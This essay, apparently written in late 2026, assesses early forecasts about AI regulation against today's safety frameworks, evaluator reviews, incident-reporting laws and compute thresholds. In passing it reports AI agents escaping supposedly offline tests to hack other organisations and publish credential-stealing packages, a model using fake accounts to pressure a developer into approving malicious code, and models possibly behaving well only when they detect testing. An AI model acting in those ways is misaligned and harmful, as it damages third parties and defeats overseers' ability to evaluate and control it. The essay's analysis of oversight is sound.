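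But companies can rewrite their own frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't show the risk was acceptable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Hibbard warned in 2003 that even "generally well-meaning institutions may fatally compromise safety for mildly selfish motives". No compromise so far has been fatal, and Amodei can point to decisions that cost Anthropic money, such as strict filters against biological weapons. But Hibbard was right that well-meaning companies would come under commercial pressure.

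Companies have also begun to publish arguments that their models are safe, and to let outsiders criticise those arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial version, released with reviews by METR and another team at Anthropic. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had grown into a long chain of numbered claims, such as that severe hidden misalignment (goals the developer didn't intend) is very unlikely. It also contains embarrassing admissions, including one listed by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, in one case, agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions.

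In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from models as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version by Anthropic led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

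The reviewers were only partly independent. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, so the criticism appeared in full. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later and based on much better access, also disagreed publicly with the company. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

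Governments also evaluate AI models. Britain founded the first AI safety institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. It also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review that Bengio chairs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was because of improved training or because the models could tell they were being tested.

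That disagreement shows a weakness in Yudkowsky's plan. He thought informal pressure would help only if the people applying it had a workable theory of Friendliness, and nobody has one. Evaluators can catch careless companies, but they can't yet certify that a company is being careful. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control, and that training may only teach models to do well on the tests.

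### Could anyone keep it secret?

Hibbard thought that developers might hide the first intelligent machines, but not for long, because they would probably build them in an open society like the United States, "with lots of whistle blowers".

Whistleblowers did appear. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Journalists exposed the agreements, and OpenAI stopped enforcing them. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter demanding the right to warn the public about risks. In 2026 someone leaked a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted.

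Companies still keep much secret, including the details of their unreleased models, and whistleblowers can reveal only what somebody has noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. In July, Anthropic disclosed three of the cases, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but staff discovered it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR.

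Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as serious. Apparently no employee knew about the January incident before August, so none could have leaked it. Hibbard had assumed that the people inside a project would know what their machines were doing.

| Forecast or recommendation | Grade in December 2026 |
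|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001: public disapproval will mostly be technophobic panic | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: misinformation may well peak at the worst time | Too vague to score |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: well-informed opponents of AI are "spectacularly unlikely" | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: use informal pressure, with tests and metrics | Partly borne out |
| Hibbard, 2003: people will become alarmed once machines surprise them | Borne out |
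| Hibbard, 2003: whistleblowers will make secrecy short-lived | Partly borne out |
| Hibbard, 2006: effective regulation needs a mass movement | Untested |
| AAAI panel, 2009: an intelligence explosion is unlikely | Untested |
| AAAI panel, 2009: reassure the public about radical outcomes | Wrong |
| AAAI panel, 2009: prepare for malicious uses of AI | Borne out |

### The institutions nobody described

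Yudkowsky expected, and hoped, that the projects closest to a hard takeoff would take Friendliness more seriously than the rest. In a sense they do, since people worried about superintelligence helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all three have employed large teams to work on safety. Thorstad lists Anthropic among institutions influenced by the singularity hypothesis, alongside university research centres and charities.

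But Yudkowsky imagined a project that would prioritize safety and finish before its rivals. None of the old texts describes several companies that each warn about the technology, compete to build it, and justify competing by saying that someone careful should lead. Amodei calls his version of this argument a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier can raise standards for the whole industry. Other companies did copy Anthropic's framework, which gives his argument some support. The same reasoning also gives every company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals a reason to go faster.

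The safety teams have less power than their prominence suggests. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. *Fortune* later reported that the team never received that computing power, and OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned, saying that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic.

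By November 2026 Anthropic was facing the same charge. The non-profit Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included Judea Pearl, whose work on causality Yudkowsky had used to measure the insights AI still needed.

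Evaluators with access to a company's secrets are also new. Early in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published it as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, but they still need that company's permission for access. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked in July.

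## Was regulation as unworkable as many of them predicted?

Yudkowsky preferred informal pressure because he expected laws to fail. He wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* that if anyone persuaded Congress to regulate AI, he would expect the final rules to be "completely unworkable". According to Hibbard, most members of the SL4 list also wanted AI left unregulated. The European Union and three American states have since passed laws on the most capable AI models, so we can compare the old objections with real rules.

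### The case against regulation in 2001

Yudkowsky had heard many proposals to require some feature in AI designs, and in every case the feature was supposed to be "unbreakable" or "absolute". The proposals were usually modeled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids robots to injure people. He thought such rules appealed to anyone who imagined that an AI would naturally want to dominate humans. He planned instead for an AI that wanted to be Friendly and could correct its programmers' mistakes, including mistakes about its goals. A legislator intent on restraining the AI would see that ability as a loophole and close it.

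He had no more faith in a review board of "elderly but distinguished scientists". Nobody expected a committee to work out how to build AI, so he saw no reason to expect one to work out how to make it Friendly. A board would also have to choose a theory of Friendliness and impose it on everyone. He expected his own theory to improve, and feared that political influence would replace open argument about it.

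Yudkowsky argued that even a correct theory would be hard to enforce. He contrasted AI with nanotechnology, where one set of guidelines recommended that self-replicating devices encrypt their blueprints so that any copying error would scramble them. An inspector can check for that encryption fairly easily, but can't check whether programmers have fooled themselves about what they are teaching an AI. He compared a Friendliness law to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code divided into clean, independent parts. Programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that looked modular but wasn't. He concluded that no law could both guarantee a Friendly AI and be objectively checkable in court.

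He also thought a safeguard already existed, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to solve the problem. And he objected on moral grounds that having a bright idea doesn't entitle anyone to power over other people.

### Hibbard's three choices

In May 2003 Hibbard answered that history "vividly teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals". He also thought the researchers' intentions would hardly matter, because their employers would set the AI's goals. He wanted an agency with the power to monitor AI development and enforce rules.

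Yudkowsky replied the next day, in a message that Hibbard kept on his website. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the real danger was that someone would do it by accident. He knew of no guidelines that could make a project safe unless its researchers understood enough to have written the same guidelines themselves. He dismissed the possibility of forcing Friendliness on a developer who opposed it, writing, "No way. Not a chance."

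He then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected them all. Two of them describe today's industry well. One was that an AI's power would depend on its computing resources, with everyone using much the same kind of design. The other was that AI would enter society gradually, as everyone's technology improved at about the same rate. Two others have failed, because developers can't fully specify an AI's morality and be sure of getting it, and neither government officials nor anyone else can tell from a design whether it is safe. Hibbard understood the industry that governments would have to regulate, but was too hopeful about how much a regulator could learn by inspecting its products.

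Yudkowsky also conceded that powerful organisations might own programs that had large social effects but couldn't rapidly improve themselves. He wasn't worried about those programs, and said he might treat them as ordinary politics. Most of the AI that people have used so far fits that description, so the two men were partly arguing about different kinds of AI.

Later that month Hibbard set out three choices for governments. They could prohibit AI, which he thought impossible. They could leave it alone, which he called "politically impossible" and almost certainly unsafe. Or they could regulate it, "the best choice among a set of bad alternatives". He thought regulating AI before any real breakthrough would do harm, and admitted regulation guaranteed nothing.

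Hibbard answered the usual objections to regulation. When people argued that officials were too stupid to judge an AI, he pointed out that governments had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and said designers would have to satisfy regulators that their work was safe. Others feared that regulation would slow honest projects and let lawbreakers finish first. He replied that lawbreakers would have to hide their large computers, skilled staff and network traffic. That was a good answer for the kind of AI companies went on to build, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide.

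### Paying for safety, or reviewing research

John McGinnis agreed with Yudkowsky that governments knew too little, but still wanted them to act. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he argued that the American government couldn't write clear requirements for a safe AI project, or even define the finished product. That also made a prize difficult, since someone has to decide when a competitor has won it. He recommended grants like those the National Institutes of Health gives for medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that advanced AI and included suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked.

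The idea is sensible, because a panel can judge which of two proposals is better without knowing exactly what a safe AI looks like. McGinnis's case against rules was weaker. He wrote that a government would struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents, because institutions "no richer than colleges" did AI research. That was true in 2010, but no college could now pay to train a leading model.

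Governments have tried McGinnis's alternative, public funding for safe AI, on a small scale. Britain's AI Security Institute opened a £15 million fund for AI alignment research in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every four hours. A fund of that size can support useful research, but keeping publicly funded safe AI ahead of the alternatives, as McGinnis hoped, would take far more money.

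Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox wanted something much stricter. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), they called it unethical to research AGI without designing for safety in advance. They proposed expert boards like those that have overseen university experiments on people since the 1970s. A board would read each research proposal and decide whether it was narrow AI, such as mail sorting or spellchecking, or might lead to AGI. Narrow research could go ahead. The board could respond to other proposals with anything from supervision to a complete ban.

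Fox was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, and the institute put its name on the paper, so the proposal deserves some credit for going against its authors' own side. Like Yudkowsky, they thought little of Asimov's laws, because a superintelligence could probably get round any rule about its behaviour, so the boards they proposed would restrict the researchers instead.

A review board would have difficulty telling narrow AI research from general AI research. Google researchers presented the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. A board would probably have passed it as narrow AI, and the design was already public by the time anyone saw how general it was. No government has set up such boards. One that reviewed the training of large models, but not early ideas, might do better.

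Opinion around the institute kept changing. Yudkowsky (2008) had already accepted that reporting rules and penalties might help if AI developed without sharp jumps. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey published under the institute's new name, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014) named regulation as one of the five most promising medium-term proposals.

### What the laws require

ChatGPT was the "AGI Sputnik moment" that Goertzel and Pitt thought regulation might need. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) reports that the Act originally covered only AI systems built for a specific purpose. Legislators added a section on general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. By July 2025, only China and the European Union required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms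 from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

Under the EU's AI Act, the developers of the most capable models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a model off the market and fine the developer.

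California's SB 53 came next, followed by New York's RAISE Act and then Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar, except that only Illinois requires audits. All three apply above a compute threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

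| Law | Applies from | Deadline for incident reports | Independent audit | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | Not required, but the Commission can test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
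| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Mostly January 2027 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | $3 million |

The figure for the Illinois fine comes from Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, published when the bill passed. Developers in Illinois must report an incident within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

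The central duty in the state laws is to publish a safety framework and follow it. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, requires the framework to explain how the developer decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous and how it responds. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer has to publish any important change to the framework within 30 days and justify it.

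To help keep auditors honest, the same text bars them from having a financial interest in the developer or charging a fee that depends on their findings. Auditors see unredacted documents, though the developer may require them to read these on its premises and forbid copying. The public gets a summary and a redacted report.

Congress has passed nothing comparable to the three state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework", while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging patchwork. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, but that December President Trump made the states' position less secure by ordering the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

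### Lawmakers did not write Asimov's laws

Yudkowsky was wrong about what lawmakers would choose. These four laws regulate what companies test, publish and report, and none of them prescribes an AI's goals or requires an unbreakable command inside it. China comes closer to his forecast. Since 2023 it has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", but the rule applies to their output, and developers can choose how to meet it.

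He had assumed that a law about AI safety must describe a safe AI. But governments often regulate things they don't fully understand, such as company finances, by requiring companies to report on them and punishing those that lie. His own 2008 suggestion, that researchers be required to report their safety strategies, was much closer to what happened.

Much of his worry about a single official theory also doesn't apply to this approach, since each company writes its own framework. The Illinois bill does create some pressure towards uniformity by requiring developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards. If regulators made one standard compulsory, his warning would become relevant again.

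Hibbard's forecast that unregulated AI was politically impossible did better, although he overestimated how strict the rules would be. He thought people would reject unregulated AI just as they would reject unregulated nuclear power. A nuclear power operator must convince a regulator that a station is safe before running it. AI developers need no such approval in Europe or in any of the three states. The Illinois bill does require large developers to register before operating in the state, but to register they only have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee.

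### The first real test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Regulators would want to hear about such an event, but the laws covered it badly.

The EU Act's definition of a serious incident was written before legislators added general-purpose models to the Act. LawAI explains that the definition covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the break-in, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. The Act also may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and such a model did most of the hacking.

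OpenAI reported the incident to the Commission anyway. It did not report an earlier incident, in May, when its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages. Some of these packages tried to steal users' credentials.

California's law has a similar gap. Three of its four kinds of reportable incident require that physical harm has already happened, so an agent that escapes and hacks another company will often fall outside them. The fourth is deception by a model that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and a developer can't be sure when that is true. Even when an incident is reportable, the developer has to give only a short description, and the law doesn't let the state's emergency office demand an investigation. The bill the Illinois senate passed used the same four categories.

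These faults are serious, but nobody needed a theory of Friendliness to find them, and legislators can fix them through ordinary legislation. California's governor has already issued an order asking officials to recommend a better definition. LawAI suggests requiring developers to report observable events, such as a model carrying out an autonomous cyberattack or getting around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. A court could check whether such an event happened.

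The law is less prepared for damage caused by AI. LawAI thinks prosecutors could try to apply the main US anti-hacking law when an AI agent breaks into a computer, but courts would first have to decide difficult questions about intent. Yudkowsky's other 2008 suggestion, penalizing researchers whose AIs cause damage, raises the same questions.

### Can a checkable rule be enough?

The comparison with modular code still holds. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as a move from transparency to verification, but the auditor mainly verifies that a company has followed its own framework and the law's procedures. A company with a weak framework could pass every year, just as a programmer can write code that only looks modular. Yudkowsky's claim stands because nobody has written a law that guarantees a safe AI and that a court can check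 compliance with.

It proves less than he thought, though. Rules for cars save many lives even though they don't prevent every crash. A guarantee matters most if people can't recover from the first serious failure, as Yudkowsky expected with a sudden takeoff. If smaller failures come first, as they did in 2026, a law that reveals them gives people a chance to prevent bigger ones.

The laws could plausibly make AI safer in other ways. Once a company has to follow its published framework, breaking a promise in it becomes an offence, although the company can still change the promise. Employees who report dangers get legal protection. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a company doesn't admit wrongdoing by reporting an incident, which gives it one less reason to keep quiet.

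The American fines are unlikely to deter anyone. At its recent rate, Anthropic spends $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. The European penalty is more serious, since a company with $50 billion in turnover could owe $1.5 billion. It is too early to know whether any of these measures has prevented harm, because California's law is less than a year old, the Commission's powers are newer still, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

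### Who can be trusted to judge?

Yudkowsky's faith in the leading projects was partly justified, since they employ many of the best safety researchers. But those researchers don't run the companies, as the history of OpenAI's superintelligence team shows. And no one has solved the problem that was supposed to make outside supervision pointless.

He was right that officials would know less than the leading developers. But by his own reasoning, a review board could help if it was more competent than at least one leading project, which is fairly easy with about ten projects near the front. Outsiders can also be useful without knowing more than the company. For example, just collecting transcripts for METR led Anthropic's staff to the January break-in, which they had missed for seven months.

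A harder problem for Hibbard is that governments have aims of their own. Early in 2026, the American defence department insisted on a contract that would let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. As LawAI recounts, the department then declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. A federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing. In a separate case, a judge in California found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it.

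Hibbard had warned that governments would want AI to serve political and military power, and he relied on voters, acting through their government, to prevent this. In this dispute, the company defended limits on its AI and the government tried to remove them. An agency enforcing safety rules would have been part of that government, and Hibbard didn't explain how it could overrule the military.

| Forecast or recommendation | Grade in December 2026 |
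|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001: the only enforceable rules will be like Asimov's laws | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: any AI regulations from Congress will be "completely unworkable" | Untested |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: a review board would know too little to help | Partly borne out |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: no law can be checkable in court and also guarantee safety | Borne out |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: the leading projects will have the people best able to make AI safe | Partly borne out |
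| Hibbard, 2003: unregulated AI is politically impossible | Partly borne out |
| Hibbard, 2003: designers will have to satisfy regulators that their designs are safe | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2008: laws could make researchers report their safety strategies | Borne out |
| McGinnis, 2010: fund safe AI instead of regulating AI | Partly borne out |
| Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012: have expert boards review AI research in advance | Untested |

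## How close did a regulation drafted in 2003 come to today's compute rules?

During his argument with Hibbard on SL4 in May 2003, Yudkowsky complained that people called for regulation but never proposed a particular rule. He challenged them to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would make a safe outcome more likely if a government tried to enforce it. He said nobody had yet managed to. Three days later, Hibbard (2003) replied with a draft regulation in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement, and he expected professionals to improve the draft.

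### What the draft required

The one-sentence rule covers any machine that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations per second. By learning, Hibbard meant that the machine's responses to inputs change over time. Such a machine must have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value, the thing it learns to get more of. Experts on human behaviour would use examples to train a separate program to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language.

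Hibbard wanted N to be high enough to exclude ordinary programs and low enough to cover any machine much more intelligent than a person. He guessed 10^15, based on the opinions of various experts. The rule wouldn't apply to most weather models, which need a lot of computing but don't learn. Owners of other harmless programs could ask for an exemption, and inspectors would check how they used their machines.

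He thought enforcement would be hard but temporary, because safe superintelligent machines would eventually take over the job. His strict version allowed only a government project like the Manhattan Project to develop learning machines above the limit. A looser version also licensed private projects that accepted inspectors inside their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were following the rule.

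Most of his ideas for catching illegal projects concern hardware. Chip factories are less widespread than chips, he wrote, so a government could make manufacturers build a monitor into every chip above a certain speed, which he set at a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N. If the monitor detected that the chip was working with many others on one closely connected problem, it would shut the chip down unless the owner had an inspection certificate. He took the idea from TCPA, an industry plan he opposed, which he thought would put copyright protection into every chip.

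A government could also allow fast chips to be sold only to inspected server centres. Hibbard thought 10^12 operations per second would be plenty for anyone else, since people needed local computing power mainly for pictures and sound. Police could recruit informers among AI designers, who would be open to bribes and would "get into feuds and turn each other in". Internationally, he proposed treaties and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants.

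### The goal its author withdrew

Yudkowsky replied the same day that an AI could satisfy the happiness goal by giving people "euphoride", an imaginary drug that makes them blissful, or by replacing them with quintillions of tiny mannequins. The AI would seem to work well while it was too weak to do either, so tests would not reveal the problem. He thought the draft also showed why legislators were dangerous, writing that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows" (Yudkowsky, 2003).

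Hibbard (2003) answered the next day that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world and use it to predict the long-term effects of its actions. It would learn that family, freedom, friends and meaningful work make people happy, and that drug addiction makes them unhappy. He wrote that babies love their mothers at first for warmth and milk, and later for much more. He also valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

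This answer doesn't resolve the objection. A machine's model of the world, if good, would include the fact that people don't want drugs forced on them. But the machine's goal is whatever the recognition program measures, and a drugged smile might score as well as any other. Hibbard fairly complained in return that the Singularity Institute had defined Friendliness so abstractly that a company could interpret it however it liked, whereas an inspector could at least examine a program that recognises happy faces.

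In 2004, Hibbard revised his idea so that the machine would keep updating its notion of happiness with people's agreement. When Yudkowsky later suggested that Hibbard's AI might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces, Hibbard (2006) protested that no superintelligence would make such a stupid mistake. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that an AI with the kind of goal he had proposed would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. That is close to Yudkowsky's point about the drug, though Hibbard credited two other researchers with the general problem and still rejected the smiley-face scenario.

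In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) proposed a fix in which the AI would judge possible futures by the values people held at an earlier time, so it would gain nothing by changing those values later. The book's title page lists MIRI, the institute he had once criticised, as one of his affiliations.

A mild version of the problem has since appeared. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, and traced the fault partly to training on users' thumbs-up ratings. Nobody has built a machine powerful enough to test either man's full prediction. But if Congress had passed the draft in 2003, every developer above the limit would have had to use a goal that its inventor later rejected, which is the danger Yudkowsky had seen in review boards.

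### A speed limit and a total

Hibbard's N is a rate, while the best-known thresholds in AI law are totals. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. California's SB 53 uses 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 50 times the European figure and about five times the Californian one.

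A machine running at Hibbard's limit would need about 317 years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations and about 3,170 years to reach California's. A developer would need a machine about 1,300 times as fast as that limit to reach the European threshold in 90 days.

In 2003, the limit N was about 25 times the speed of the world's fastest computer, Japan's Earth Simulator, which did about 4×10^13 operations per second. Today a single H100 chip does about 10^15, so a university laboratory training any program on one would have to follow the rule or ask for an exemption. The largest AI data centre runs at about 1.5 million times the limit.

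Hibbard's cap on chips for ordinary buyers would have caused problems even sooner. AlexNet's developers trained it in 2012 on two video-game graphics cards, each capable of about 1.6×10^12 operations per second. Under the cap, only an inspected server centre could have bought them. A PlayStation 5 is about ten times as fast as he thought any home user would need.

Like Moravec and Bostrom, Hibbard left out the computing needed for training, and his N lies between their estimates of the brain's computing power. For training, total computation is a better measure than speed, because a slow machine can produce the same model as a fast one if it runs for longer.

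Officials depend on developers to report the total computation used in training. A rate of computation is easier to check from outside, because an inspector can count the chips. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it. The guidelines assume developers can tell in advance, since a large training run takes a lot of planning.

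President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used both kinds of threshold. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The second threshold was the direct counterpart of N and was 100,000 times higher. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Law, proposal or neither

| Hibbard's draft, 2003 | Closest counterpart in December 2026 | Status |
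|---|---|---|
| Regulate learning machines above 10^15 operations per second | Extra duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations (EU) or 10^26 (California) | Law |
| Exempt ordinary learning programs | EU guidelines that leave out models with a narrow purpose | Official guidance |
| Make human happiness the only initial goal | None | Neither |
| Sell fast chips only to inspected server centres | US export licences, with checks on some foreign customers | Law, for exports |
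| Build monitors into chips | Location checks on exported chips | Proposed |
| License private AI projects | Registration in Illinois, without any safety approval | Law, from January 2027 |
| Put inspectors inside design teams | The European Commission's power to test models | Law, but weaker |
| Create an international inspection agency | An international body to monitor AI safety | Proposed |

The EU's exemptions closely match those in Hibbard's draft. In the EU, a model that only transcribes speech doesn't count as general-purpose AI, however much computing went into it, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. But the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even when it falls below the threshold. Hibbard's draft gave regulators no such power, so a dangerous machine that ran at just under 10^15 would have been legal.

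Embedded inspectors are much further from current practice. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the Commission's unit for evaluating models had only 36 staff in late July. That is hardly enough to keep a team inside every leading developer. METR's team at Anthropic is closer to what Hibbard described, but it has no legal powers.

The international agency exists only as an idea. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Finland and Norway lead the initiative, that 20 other countries have signed it and that the EU supports it. The United States opposes international regulation of AI.

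### Controls on chips

The United States has changed its restrictions on chip exports to China several times since 2022, and it relaxed them in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* explains that officials used to presume they would refuse a licence, but now consider chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports.) A US laboratory has to test the chips first.

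Exporters must also list any intended remote customers in certain countries and describe how the buyer will keep out forbidden remote users, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. These requirements resemble Hibbard's certified server centres but rely on paperwork.

Export officials measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. According to Compute Law Blog, the ceiling for case-by-case review is a TPP of 21,000, or about 1.3×10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. So a single chip faster than Hibbard's N can now qualify for export to China.

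Chinese companies could sometimes rent chips in other countries instead of importing them. BIS (2026) says the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

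That threshold is a rate, like N, and equals about 7.5×10^17 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 750 times Hibbard's limit. Roughly 760 H100s running at full speed would reach it, and they would take about five months to perform the 10^25 operations in the EU's threshold.

The rule also resembles the draft in how it treats clusters. Hibbard's monitors would have looked for chips working together on closely connected problems. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the American limit applies across "linked data centers", which share work as if they were one facility. Without that clause, an operator could stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

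But these export rules control who gets computing power. They don't limit what an American company can train on American chips in the United States. Hibbard wanted the same hardware controls to apply to everyone, starting with his own country, and to help enforce a safety rule.

Monitoring inside the chip is still a proposal. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop AI chips from being smuggled to China. It would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. The options include inspections, statements by the companies that hold the chips, and "pings", in which a chip answers a signal from a computer at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the signal was sent, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away.

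The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Supporters hope to include the bill in the annual defence act. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip measures for that act on 3 December, but Congress had not passed them.

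Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee approved in March requires only one of the options. If officials chose inspections, these would be "periodic" and need not be random, so a smuggler could move the chips before the inspectors came. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. It also applies to Hibbard's draft, which doesn't say how often inspectors would visit or whether they would give notice.

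Even a perfect location check would reveal only where a chip is, whereas Hibbard's monitor was supposed to recognise what the chip was doing and stop it. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American think tank, studied two mechanisms that are much closer to Hibbard's but aren't in the bill: a chip that stops working unless its owner renews a licence, and a chip that can't join a large cluster.

### Insight or luck?

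Hibbard deserves more credit for a good guess if he had good reasons for it, and Hibbard (2003) had given several three days before the draft. He expected that a machine would need a great deal of experience before it could use its intelligence well, so years or decades would pass between the first intelligent machines and superintelligence, giving governments time to act. In the draft he added that machine intelligence would almost certainly first appear in a facility like the one that housed the Earth Simulator, not in a garage. He was right about the facilities, which is why governments can use computing power to decide which developers to regulate.

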